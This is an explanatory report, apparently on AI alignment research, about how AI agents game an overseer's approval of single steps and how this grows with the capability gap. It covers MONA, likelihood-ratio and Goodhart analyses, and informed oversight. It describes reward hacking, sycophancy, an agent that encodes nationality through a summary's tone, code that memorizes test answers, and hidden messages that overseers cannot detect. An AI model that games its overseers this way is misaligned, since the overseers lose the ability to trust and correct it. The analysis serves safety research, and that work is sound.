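# How approval gaming within a single step grows with the capability gap between agent and overseer

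## What is approval gaming within a single step, and what is the capability gap?

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries out behaviour and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In chess or Go, the rules determine the score. No such rules exist for a research plan or a page of legal advice, so developers let a judge supply the score, and judges make mistakes. A procedure that searches for high scores will find some of those mistakes and reinforce behaviour that exploits them. This is usually called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Approval gaming within a single step is the narrowest form of reward hacking, in which one piece of behaviour, taken alone, earns a good rating that it does not deserve.

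The agent is the AI system that proposes or takes steps and learns from their ratings. The overseer is the person, model, or combination of them that rates the steps. A step is the agent's behaviour between one rating and the next, which may be a chat reply or an hour of work at a computer. Approval is the rating the overseer gives a step before seeing what it leads to. For example, a client who signs off an architect's drawing is giving approval, while one who waits until after the first winter in the house is judging an outcome.

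### Training on one step at a time

The question of this report arises most sharply for a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent's policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing actions, picks in each state $s_i$ the action with the highest reward now plus the highest expected rewards later:

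$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ discounts rewards that lie further off. MONA deletes the sum over future rewards and puts a forecast in its place:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that the overseer can foresee and likes. The overseer must not base $r^A$ on the action's observed consequences, since that would bring future rewards back into the agent's training signal.

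David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, explained in a 2025 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP that $r^I$ is often zero until the end of a long task, because an unfinished plan has achieved nothing yet. On steps where $r^I$ is zero, approval is the entire training signal, so an agent that games approval games its whole reward. Lindner also described the common practice of training chatbots on human ratings of single replies as "basically MONA already", so the problem exists whether or not anyone adopts MONA.

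How well the method works therefore depends on the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if $r^A$ equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, the MONA agent also acts optimally. Real overseers' forecasts are less accurate. Heath (2026) tested approval from a learned model in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an independent study that has not been peer reviewed. In a small grid monitored by a camera, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two. In the data that the original team released, ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating 91.5% of the time, and MONA with exact approval never did. With the best of the learned overseers, the agent did not cheat either, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. Most of that shortfall may come from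 short training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps and the original runs took about a million. Because the agent mostly failed at the task, the absence of cheating is little evidence of safety.

### What short-sighted training removes and what it leaves

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, a policy takes an undesired action and receives a high reward for it. In multi-step reward hacking, a policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps and receives a high total reward. At least two of those steps must be jointly necessary for that total but not individually sufficient.

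One of their experiments contains both kinds. An agent receives a programming problem in plain language. In its first step, it writes ten tests for a solution, and a language model scores them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. In its second step, it writes the program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that made the second step easy. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The program passed all ten tests without sorting anything. This is multi-step because neither the tests nor the program would earn the reward alone. The MONA agent, with the same scoring, wrote a program that sorted the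 list.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives the reason. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has this incentive over the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has it over every state and reward from the current step to the end of the task. The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The incentive exists exactly where a path of arrows runs from the action, through the quantity, to something that counts as reward. Under MONA later rewards do not count, so no such path runs through a later state or reward.

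This theorem is about what training encourages, so an agent may still carry over bad aims from earlier training, or stumble on a harmful plan whose every step happens to look good. The theorem also has no term for ability, which matters more for the present question. Weak and strong agents both have an incentive to control the current approval, and the theorem doesn't determine how often either will succeed. Farquhar and colleagues identify this remaining incentive and give the example of an agent making a human rater think that an action will lead to desirable outcomes.

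The agent can also game a single step in the programming task. It sees the tests by the second step, so it can write a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected output. The program passes every test but is useless on any other input. This requires no setup in an earlier step, so MONA's objective gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened in the experiments, more under ordinary reinforcement learning than under MONA. The team limited it by penalizing programs 0.002 points per character. At that rate, 500 characters cancel a perfect test score, and a separate branch for each of ten tests takes many characters. The second step was scored by tests rather than a person, so the example illustrates single-step gaming in general better than it illustrates gaming a human's approval.

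Approval gaming within a single step can cause harm after that step. Filan imagined an agent that sets up a corporate structure. The overseer thinks through the plan and correctly foresees large profits, but approves it without seeing that the profits will come from shady conduct. The agent receives approval for that one step, much earlier than the damage occurs.

### Three parts of the capability gap

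The capability gap is how far the agent exceeds the overseer in the abilities relevant to judging a step. At least three abilities are involved, and an agent can be far ahead of the overseer in one and behind in another, so the gap is not a single quantity.

The most obvious gap is in knowledge of the task. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who cannot tell such a move from a real blunder cannot rate either properly. AlphaGo could play Go very well but could not argue for its moves at all, and its score did not depend on anyone's approval.

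A second ability is predicting what the overseer will approve of. Chatbots that learn from users' ratings tend towards sycophancy, which means choosing the reply that matches what the user already believes over the one that is true. A chatbot can do this even if it knows less about the subject than the user does, provided it can guess which answer the user would like to hear.

Persuasive skill changes the overseer's judgement, whereas prediction only anticipates it. Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues gives a small example. An agent summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, although the artificial data made nationality a perfect guide to the right decision. In one variant, approval for a summary depended on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy's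 decisions followed that tone. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the slant could be strong. One applicant earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113 of it. When the file described her as Welsh, the summary mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio, but when the file described her as English, the summary presented the same figures as an extremely low margin in need of careful consideration.

Better knowledge of the task helps an agent both take good steps and disguise bad ones. Predicting the overseer's judgments helps it get higher ratings whether or not the step is good. Persuasion can get the overseer to give a sound but unfamiliar idea fair consideration, which is one reason to let the agent explain a step before the overseer rates it. MONA permits such explanations, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that they can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

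### Mistakes and selected steps

A bad step can win approval without being gamed. Early in training, the programming agent had to return the smaller of two numbers and wrote code that returned the larger. (The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve.) A hurried overseer could easily approve this code, but that is not why the agent wrote it. The program that memorizes its test answers does count as gaming. It persists in training because it scores well and nothing there penalizes it.

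An overseer's random oversights and systematic biases look identical in a count of approved bad steps, but they affect training differently. Training largely averages out random oversights. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in the camera grid, the agent could learn the intended behaviour even with heavy noise, though it then had to optimize over several moves instead of one. If the overseer regularly prefers a fault to the correct answer, however, the agent gets slightly more approval each time it commits that fault, so training makes the fault more common. In his conversation with Filan, Lindner called random noise "pretty benign" and thought systematic bias was potentially more of a problem.

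An agent can game approval without intending to deceive. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which lets resistant bacteria multiply without any planning on their part. In the same way, an honest mistake can become a gamed step if it happens to please the overseer and training reinforces it for that reason.

Measuring the effect of the gap requires separating honest errors from gaming. An agent that knows its task better should make fewer honest errors, but it may also have more ways to make a bad step look good. Approved bad steps include both kinds, so their total could fall while gaming rises. Whether approval still separates good steps from bad ones depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often good and bad steps are approved.

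### Two expectations

On one view, gaming grows with the gap. A more able agent has more bad steps available that an overseer would approve, and it is better at identifying them. Farquhar and colleagues anticipate that AI capabilities will eventually exceed people's ability to detect failures reliably. Cutting the work into smaller steps may not help much against some of this gaming, since flattery can fit into a single sentence. Filan guessed that, for faults like sycophancy, an AI system needs "not very long" to corrupt its oversight.

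Others expect single steps to stay easy enough to check. Lindner argues that one step gives an agent fewer ways to trick the overseer than ten steps would, and less chance to drift into situations that no human understands. He also argues that judging is easier than producing. He said he often recognizes a student's research proposal as a great idea, though he would not have come up with it himself. Even Move 37 lends this some support. Filan, who follows computer Go, recalled that Lee Sedol came back to the board and thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it, and that the commentators found it unusual but seemed to more or less understand it.

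The second view is plausible as a comparison between short and long stretches of work by the same agent, but it does not follow that one step by a vastly more able agent is easier to check than ten steps by a modest one. Farquhar and colleagues call their own version a pragmatic argument and make it conditional on designers keeping steps small enough to evaluate accurately. For example, the team could add a length penalty to remedy the memorized answers because it had seen what the agent was doing. A wide capability gap would take away an overseer's ability to see this.

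The danger may not rise steadily as the capability gap grows. Filan suggested that the overseer most at risk may be one of intermediate ability, who can foresee that a plan will succeed but cannot see that it does so by bad means. An overseer who foresees nothing would have no reason to approve the plan's odd-looking first move. Lindner agreed with the logic but thought the intermediate case unlikely, except perhaps where the forecast comes from something like a prediction market.

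The original experiments do not show which of these expectations is correct, because they had almost no capability gap. In the programming task, the agent and the model that rated its tests were the same version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the agent was instructed to program badly.

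## When does approval tell the overseer anything about a step?

Approval of a step means little until one knows how often the overseer also approves bad steps. A step is good here if an overseer who fully understood it, including its consequences, would want the agent to take it, and bad otherwise. The true approval rate is the share of good steps that the overseer approves, and the false approval rate is the share of bad steps that the overseer approves. Approval is informative when these rates differ. When they are equal, an approved step is just as likely to be good as one picked at random from everything the agent proposed.

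### Approval as a test

The true approval rate divided by the false one is the likelihood ratio, and it acts on the odds that a step is good:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{approved})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{\text{true approval rate}}{\text{false approval rate}}$$

This is Bayes' rule, and it always holds for rates measured on the agent's own proposals. Rates measured on another agent's proposals apply to this agent only if the overseer's mistakes do not depend on which agent produced the step. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a preprint on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, makes that assumption explicitly.

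Suppose that half of an agent's steps are good, and that the overseer approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The overseer is then 4.5 times as likely to approve a good step as a bad one. This likelihood ratio of 4.5 gives an approved step an 82% chance of being good. A stronger agent might make its bad steps look good enough that the overseer approves 60% of them. The ratio then falls to 1.5, and an approved step has a 60% chance of being good. If the overseer approves 90% of the bad steps too, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 50%.

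A stronger agent usually has better ideas as well. If 80% of its steps are good, and the overseer approves 90% of the good steps and 60% of the bad ones, approval raises the chance that a step is good from 80% to 86%.

| Good steps among proposals | True approval rate | False approval rate | Likelihood ratio | Good steps among approved | Good steps among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 11% |
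| 50% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% | 50% |

Per hundred proposals, the overseer approves 45 good steps and 10 bad ones from the original agent, and 72 good and 12 bad from the agent with better ideas. The share of approved steps that are good rises from 82% to 86%, although the overseer now catches only 8 of 20 bad steps instead of 40 of 50. Anyone who judged the oversight by how approved steps turned out would conclude that it had improved. Even if the ratio fell to 1, 80% of the stronger agent's approved steps would be good, close to the 82% that a careful overseer got from the weaker one. Checking whether approval distinguishes good steps from bad ones requires comparing approved steps with rejected ones, or with everything the agent proposed.

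When an overseer approves most steps, good or bad, approval provides little information, but rejection can still provide a lot. Suppose the overseer approves 90% of good steps and 60% of bad ones. Approval then multiplies the odds that a step is good by only 1.5, while rejection divides them by 4, because the overseer rejects 10% of good steps and 40% of bad ones.

More overseers can make up for a low ratio if their mistakes are independent, because the ratios then multiply. Starting from even odds, two approvals at a ratio of 4.5 raise the chance that the step is good above 95%. At a ratio of 1.5, this takes eight approvals, and all eight overseers will approve a good step only 43% of the time. At a ratio of 1, no number of overseers is enough. Independent mistakes are also hard to get. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers,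 cites one in which nine frontier language models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes.

A ratio below 1 would mean that the overseer approves bad steps more often than good ones. This could happen if an agent's best steps look strange, as AlphaGo's Move 37 did, while its bad steps look familiar and well argued. If the true approval rate is 30% and the false approval rate is 60%, approval lowers the probability that a step is good from 50% to 33%. Aksu points out that such verdicts still carry information, because anyone who knew about the inversion could reverse them. The reversed verdicts would approve 70% of good steps and 40% of bad ones, for a ratio of 1.75. The difficulty is knowing that the verdicts are inverted, since an overseer who could tell that its approvals favoured bad steps would presumably stop giving them. An agent trained on the reversed verdicts would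 also have a new target to learn.

### What the ratio does to training

An agent in training learns from approval whether or not anybody interprets it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequences for a common training method that scores each output against others written for the same prompt. Let $p$ be the share of bad outputs, and let $J$ be the true approval rate minus the false one. In the simplest version of their model, $p$ changes at the rate

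$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If the overseer approves good outputs more often than bad ones, bad outputs die out. If the rates are equal, training teaches nothing, and if the overseer favours bad outputs, they take over. The boundary is the same as before, since $J$ is zero exactly when the likelihood ratio is 1.

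On this account, a weak overseer mostly slows learning. Moving from rates of 90% and 20% to rates of 90% and 60% cuts $J$ from 0.7 to 0.3. When half the outputs are bad, the equation predicts that the agent will learn about half as fast but still reach the same end point. Rad and colleagues tested the boundary at $J = 0$ by training a small language model to write Python programs while randomly flipping some of the verdicts. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

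The reassuring part holds only for random mistakes, not for the systematic biases that training reinforces. Rad and colleagues also note that the rates may drift during training, in which case the equation gives only the current direction.

### When approval is a score

Overseers often give a score instead of a yes or no, as MONA requires. A simple way to study scores is to write approval as $A=V+E$, where $V$ is the step's true value and $E$ is everything else that moved the rating, such as an honest misjudgement or the effect of flattery. Let $V$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $E$ be an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The variance of $A$ is $1+s^2$, of which value contributes 1. The best estimate of a step's value from its rating is therefore

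$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid A=a]=\frac{a}{1+s^2}$$

A rating of 3 predicts a value of 1.5 when $s=1$, but only 0.3 when $s=3$. Larger errors also make high ratings more common. Fewer than 2% of steps score above 3 when $s=1$, compared with about 17% when $s=3$. When $s=3$, a rating has to reach 6.7 to be as rare as a 3 is when $s=1$, and even a 6.7 predicts a value of only 0.67.

A better agent has the same effect here as in the table. If the average step is worth 2 instead of 0, the formula pulls every estimate towards 2, and with $s=3$ a rating of 3 predicts a value of 2.1. This is higher than the careful overseer's estimate for the weaker agent, but nearly all of it comes from knowing which agent did the work.

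If a wider capability gap only increased $s$, approval would become less informative and eventually not worth the effort, but it would never become completely uninformative, because $a/(1+s^2)$ rises with $a$ however large $s$ is. This conclusion assumes that the error is normally distributed and independent of value.

Independence fails if the overseer tends to overrate the worst steps in particular. With a covariance of $c$ between value and error, the estimate becomes

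$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid A=a]=\frac{1+c}{1+s^2+2c}\,a$$

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same coefficient for steps rated above a high bar. It requires value to vary more than error, which keeps the coefficient positive. With larger errors, the coefficient can be negative. For example, if $s=3$ and $c=-1.5$, a step that is one point worse has 1.5 points more error on average, so it gets half a point more approval. The coefficient is then $-0.5/7$, or about $-0.07$, and a rating of 3 predicts a value slightly below average. A negative coefficient is the graded-scale equivalent of a likelihood ratio below 1, and it occurs when each lost point of value comes with more than one point of overrating on average.

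### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are almost never enormous. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns. Formally, the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. An overseer's errors might be heavy-tailed if most bad steps got roughly fair ratings but a few were extremely convincing.

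Comparing a step of value 1 with a step of value 0 shows why that is worse. To score above a bar $t$, the better step needs an error above $t-1$, and the other needs an error above $t$. If the errors are normal with $s=1$, the better step is about 17 times as likely to clear a bar of 3 and about 110 times as likely to clear a bar of 5, so a stricter overseer gets stronger evidence. If the chance of an error above $x$ is instead $1/x^3$, the better step is 3.4 times as likely to clear a bar of 3, twice as likely to clear a bar of 5, and only 1.03 times as likely to clear a bar of 100. In this case, strictness pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1, because nearly all the steps that clear a very high bar do so through one huge error, which could have happened to any step.

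Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They assume that value and error are independent, that value has a finite mean, and that the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. They also assume that extreme values of $V$ are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Then

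$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid A\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

Selecting for ever higher approval ends up no better than not selecting at all.

The proof divides the steps rated above $t$ by their value, using a margin that grows slowly as $t$ rises. Steps far below average hardly matter, since they are rare and need an even bigger error than the others. Steps with a value close to $t$ need almost no error to be rated above it, but by assumption they are much rarer than errors of that size. Steps between the average range and $t$ need both a fairly high value and a fairly large error, and with heavy tails that combination is less likely than a single extreme error. The remaining steps have values around the average. The chance of a large enough error is almost the same for each of them, so the selected steps have the same mix of values as the original ones.

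Kwa and colleagues show that expected value grows without bound as the bar rises if the error's tail is thin enough and value has no upper limit.

Developers often penalize an agent during training for departing from its original behaviour, partly to guard against faults in the reward. They usually measure the departure with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each output. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A policy can behave almost exactly as before but very occasionally produce an output with an extremely high score. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high with almost no penalty, while its true value is no better than the original's. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but say that whether training finds one depends on the details of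 the training process.

### Which assumptions a real overseer would break

The assumption most likely to fail is that the overseer's error is independent of the step's value, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to be violated in practice. The assumption also favors the overseer. Under it, a better step is at least as likely to be approved as a worse one, so selecting on approval cannot make the average step worse. A comment on the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives this as the reason for assuming independence. It says that earlier work had already covered cases where pursuing one goal damages another, and that the more interesting result was that selection can fail even without such a conflict.

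Selecting steps by approval can do harm when the errors in approval are not independent of the steps' value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which the largest errors fall on the least valuable steps. As the approval threshold rises, the expected value of the steps that pass it falls to the lowest possible level. In one version of their example, doubling an already high threshold cuts the expected value to a quarter.

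An overseer whose ratings are right on average can still fail to identify the best steps. Kwa and colleagues describe ratings that are unbiased at every level of value, but noisy for middling steps and exact for all others. The highest ratings then go almost entirely to middling steps that were overrated by chance. The expected value of approved steps stays within the middling range however high a rating the overseer requires, even though the errors are light-tailed.

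Dependence between error and true value may already matter more than heavy tails in existing systems. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are programs trained to imitate human ratings, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Light-tailed errors should be harmless if they are independent of true value, yet earlier experiments had found that optimizing too hard against small reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest this happens because outputs with large errors also tend to have low value.

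Many overseers also use a scale with a top mark, so selection can't push approval up indefinitely. Strictly speaking, this rules out the limit in the theorem, though a long enough scale can behave much the same way over the range that matters. A short scale fails to separate excellent work from work that is merely convincing, since both get a 10. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent that is rewarded for profit only up to a cap, and so has no reason to care about very large gains or losses.

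It would help the overseer if, contrary to the assumptions, value were heavy-tailed, with a few research ideas worth vastly more than the rest. Earlier results surveyed by Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the highest ratings then still pick out the best steps, as long as the errors are light-tailed and independent of value.

### Steps chosen to pass

The theorem about high bars treats the agent's steps as draws from a fixed pool, but training changes the pool. A false approval rate is an average over the bad steps the agent proposes, so it can change even if the overseer doesn't. Suppose a task has a hundred bad solutions, and the overseer catches ninety-nine and always misses one. An agent that errs at random gets 1% of its bad steps approved. If the overseer approves 90% of good steps, the likelihood ratio is 90. If the agent instead always uses the bad solution that the overseer misses, all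 of its bad steps are approved and the ratio falls to 0.9.

Aksu puts this in the form of a game. The overseer commits to a way of judging, and the agent then chooses whichever outputs win approval most often. The worst-case false approval rate is the highest rate that any agent proposing only bad steps could achieve:

$$\alpha^{\dagger}=\sup_{g\ \text{proposes only bad steps}}P(\text{approved}\mid g)$$

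An overseer is robust if its true approval rate stays above this worst-case rate. Its approval is then informative for every possible agent. If the two rates are equal, its approval may carry no information, regardless of its ratio on ordinary mistakes.

The mathematics is sound but modest. It is Bayes' rule with the worst-case rate in place of the average one, and Aksu does not solve for what the agent would do. The standard is also very demanding. If an overseer always gives the same verdict on the same step, a single bad step that passes in each task makes the worst-case rate 100%. Hardly any human overseer could meet that standard, yet people supervise one another usefully every day because the people being supervised do not know all of their overseer's blind spots. Aksu regards programs that check mathematical proofs as robust, but Gupta and Joshi caution that such a program establishes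 only that a proof fits the formal statement, which may not express the problem the statement's author had in mind.

The worst case is best treated as one end of a range. An agent that has no information about the overseer gets roughly the average rate, and an agent that could find every blind spot would get the worst-case rate. Where a given agent falls between the two depends on its ability to find steps in those blind spots and, in training, on how often it comes across them by chance.

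In some small experiments, an agent learned to win approval for nearly all its wrong answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers and planted faults in the program that checked the answers. One faulty checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Its false approval rate rose to nearly 100% by about the fiftieth training step, after which almost every answer earned the reward and learning stalled. Another accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and the model learned to write something that looked like code, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi give the model's final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a faultless checker. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse in this way even when the false approval rate was very low at the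 start.

A blind spot does not always have this effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied accidental faults in a widely used set of programming tasks. Each task has about three tests, which accept the same wrong programs every time. Zhang trained small models on either these tests or a stricter set with about a hundred tests per task. The wrong programs earned rewards, but their share was at its long-run level from the first steps of training and did not grow over 400 steps. On new tasks, the two versions of the main model finished within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The models had already been writing the same wrong programs before training, and Zhang tentatively concludes that training selected among existing mistakes rather than teaching the models to exploit the tests.

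The models in Zhang's main experiments were very small by current standards, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. Egashira and colleagues also used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, but the faults they planted followed a simple rule that worked on every problem. In Zhang's tasks, a wrong program passed because of a gap in the tests for that particular task, so finding one gap helped little with the next. An agent that understood how the tests were written might be able to predict the gaps, which would make them easy to exploit.

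Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that whether the agent can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They add that nearly all published error rates come from fixed collections of outputs, and that the rates shift as the agent improves. A false approval rate of 20% measured on last year's agent therefore depends on that agent as well as the overseer, and has to be measured again on the steps the new agent proposes after training.

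## Does the overseer have to be more capable than the agent?

If a strong agent can find the steps that its overseer misjudges, the obvious protection is a more capable overseer, and early proposals for training on approval mostly assumed one. An unaided human can't be that overseer once agents surpass people, so it matters whether the arguments for step-by-step approval require one.

### The case for an overseer slightly ahead

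In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. When playing chess this way, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist.

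Christiano argues that an overseer needs less intelligence to rate one action at a time than to judge outcomes directly. Judging outcomes would require extreme intelligence and, in principle, the ability to evaluate the entire future. He also claims that the weaker of the agent and the overseer limits the quality of the decisions, because the agent takes an action only when it looks good to both of them.

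That limit would make Arthur rather useless if Hugh had only his everyday judgement. But Christiano says the rating can draw on long periods of thought, powerful computers and many assistants. Hugh can also judge smaller pieces of work. He could rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than its final move, and billions of well-judged small choices could add up to a system much smarter than Hugh. Finally, overseer and agent can become more capable together, with each agent helping to oversee its successor. This works only if even the simple overseers at the start can recognize a real improvement in oversight.

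Readers have concluded from the essay that an overseer only slightly smarter than the agent may be enough, since it can correct each mistake as it arises. Christiano does not say how much smarter the overseer needs to be. He lists among his main concerns whether a useful agent of this kind needs an extremely powerful overseer, and says he is cautiously optimistic. One reader's summary also states explicitly that the agent must have no information hidden from the overseer.

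### What an agent does with surplus ability

Christiano argues that the arrangement fails gracefully. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, becomes sloppy but not hostile. If Arthur turns out smarter than Hugh expected, the only problem is that he can't use all of his intelligence to devise excellent plans, and trial and error can fix that.

Under one way of rating, the agent can do no better than the overseer. Suppose Hugh, the overseer, works out the best action he can think of, rates it 1, and rates everything else 0. As Christiano points out, if Arthur, the agent, can predict Hugh perfectly, he will do exactly what Hugh would have told him to do, even if he could think of something better.

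The extra ability finds a use as soon as Hugh starts giving good ratings to proposals he would not have thought of. Suppose a modest Arthur can think of ten plans. Hugh rates the best of them 8, and it is really worth 8. A smarter Arthur thinks of an eleventh plan, which Hugh would rate 9 but which is worth only 2. Arthur's rule now tells him to choose the eleventh plan. He may know perfectly well what it is worth, but the rule consults only his forecast of Hugh's rating. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of plans Arthur can think of and $H(a)$ is Hugh's rating of plan $a$, he chooses

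$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}H(a)$$

Adding plans to $\mathcal{A}$ can never lower the highest rating, but it can lower the value of the plan that receives it. Hugh's ability limits how good Arthur's decisions can get, but not how bad. Trial and error will help only if Hugh can tell afterwards that the plan was bad.

In the Arbital essay, Christiano acknowledges that Hugh, the overseer, might overrate some actions because he doesn't understand them, and that Arthur, an agent that maximizes approval, might find and take those actions. Christiano proposes extending approval to Arthur's own reasoning. Arthur would perform a calculation only if Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for his own errors.

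That remedy requires control over the agent's reasoning, and training on ratings of finished steps provides little. The essay says that designers who search through possible agents and test only their behaviour get no control over what happens inside, and that agents which maximized approval in tests might not do so elsewhere. Christiano originally concluded that such a search could not easily produce approval-directed agents. He later thought it probably could, but made it his main priority either to handle this case or to find out exactly what stood in the way.

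Farquhar and colleagues argue, in a claim similar to the one about idle intelligence, that a MONA agent has no incentive to learn opaque strategies for pursuing a goal, because these would bring no additional approval and would probably have added drawbacks. This is convincing for strategies that aim at a later outcome, but not for opaque ways of gaming the current approval. If an overseer rewards ideas it cannot follow, nothing in training favours the ones that work over the ones that merely sound impressive.

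### When the agent knows something the overseer does not

Even an overseer that is smarter than the agent can misjudge a step, and Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains how. An overseer $B$ wants an agent $A$ to do as well as it can by the overseer's real preferences, $U$. The agent produces an output $y$ and receives the reward $B(y)$, which is the overseer's estimate of $U(y)$. If $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate relative to $A$, then maximizing $B(y)$ is the same as maximizing $U(y)$ from the agent's point of view. One way to write the condition is

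$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[B(y)-U(y)\big]=0\quad\text{for every } y \text{ that } A \text{ could produce}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the expectation given everything the agent knows. The overseer may be badly wrong about some outputs, provided the agent can't tell in advance which ones or in which direction. If the agent knows that the overseer overrates a particular output, the condition fails, and the agent can profit from that output.

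This condition depends on what each party knows about one output, not on their general intelligence. The agent may know more about that output because, while producing it, it had thoughts that the overseer never had.

In one of Arbital's examples, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over part of the solution, which counts as good if it can be extended to a complete one. The overseer can find complete solutions too, but most of them don't match the agent's part, so it can't tell whether that part is good. In another example, pictures of cats are good only if they contain no hidden messages. An overseer that can't detect the messages has to give every picture the same score, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, however much smarter the overseer is than the agent.

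Letting the agent explain its step, as MONA allows, helps more with the Sudoku problem than with the cat picture. In the Sudoku case, the agent can reveal the rest of its solution, and it is easy to reward the agent for doing so. In the cat case, there is a short proof if the picture contains a hidden message but none if it doesn't, and an agent that hid a message has no reason to provide the proof. A comment on the Arbital page draws this distinction and adds that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides, so the overseer still needs a way to get the agent to reveal arguments against its own proposal.

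Christiano's first example was an overseer that wants original art but cannot tell it from plagiarism. His later example was an agent that defends a computer system. The overseer sees every bit that crosses the network and rewards the agent when no attack seems to have happened. But a sequence of bits can look harmless and still do great damage, so the overseer must understand everything the agent understands about the bits, as well as see everything the agent sees.

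Christiano argues that even a stronger overseer may lack that understanding. Training on a large amount of data may teach the agent patterns that help it act well. The overseer can study the same data, but its explicit methods may not capture everything the agent learned.

The overseer could reject any action it does not understand. Christiano objects that some actions work reliably for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent barred from all of them would lose to competitors that can use them. He also argues that the overseer would understand some consequences of almost any action but not others, so there is no clear line between actions it understands and actions it doesn't. Arbital considers giving the overseer access to the agent's thoughts, which would supply the missing information, but the overseer would have to understand how the agent's mind works.

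The problem also remains when the overseer judges steps before seeing their results. An overseer may reasonably approve a step because similar steps have gone well before. If an earlier method of defending the network only fooled the attack detector, the overseer will remember it as a success and approve more steps like it.

An overseer that knows more than the agent can also cause trouble by how it rates actions. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh always identifies the best action correctly, but his ratings encourage recklessness because a fatal crossing gets the same 0 as needless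 caution. He can fix this by rating a crossing that ends in collapse far lower than needless caution.

### Ngo and Shah on short-sighted training

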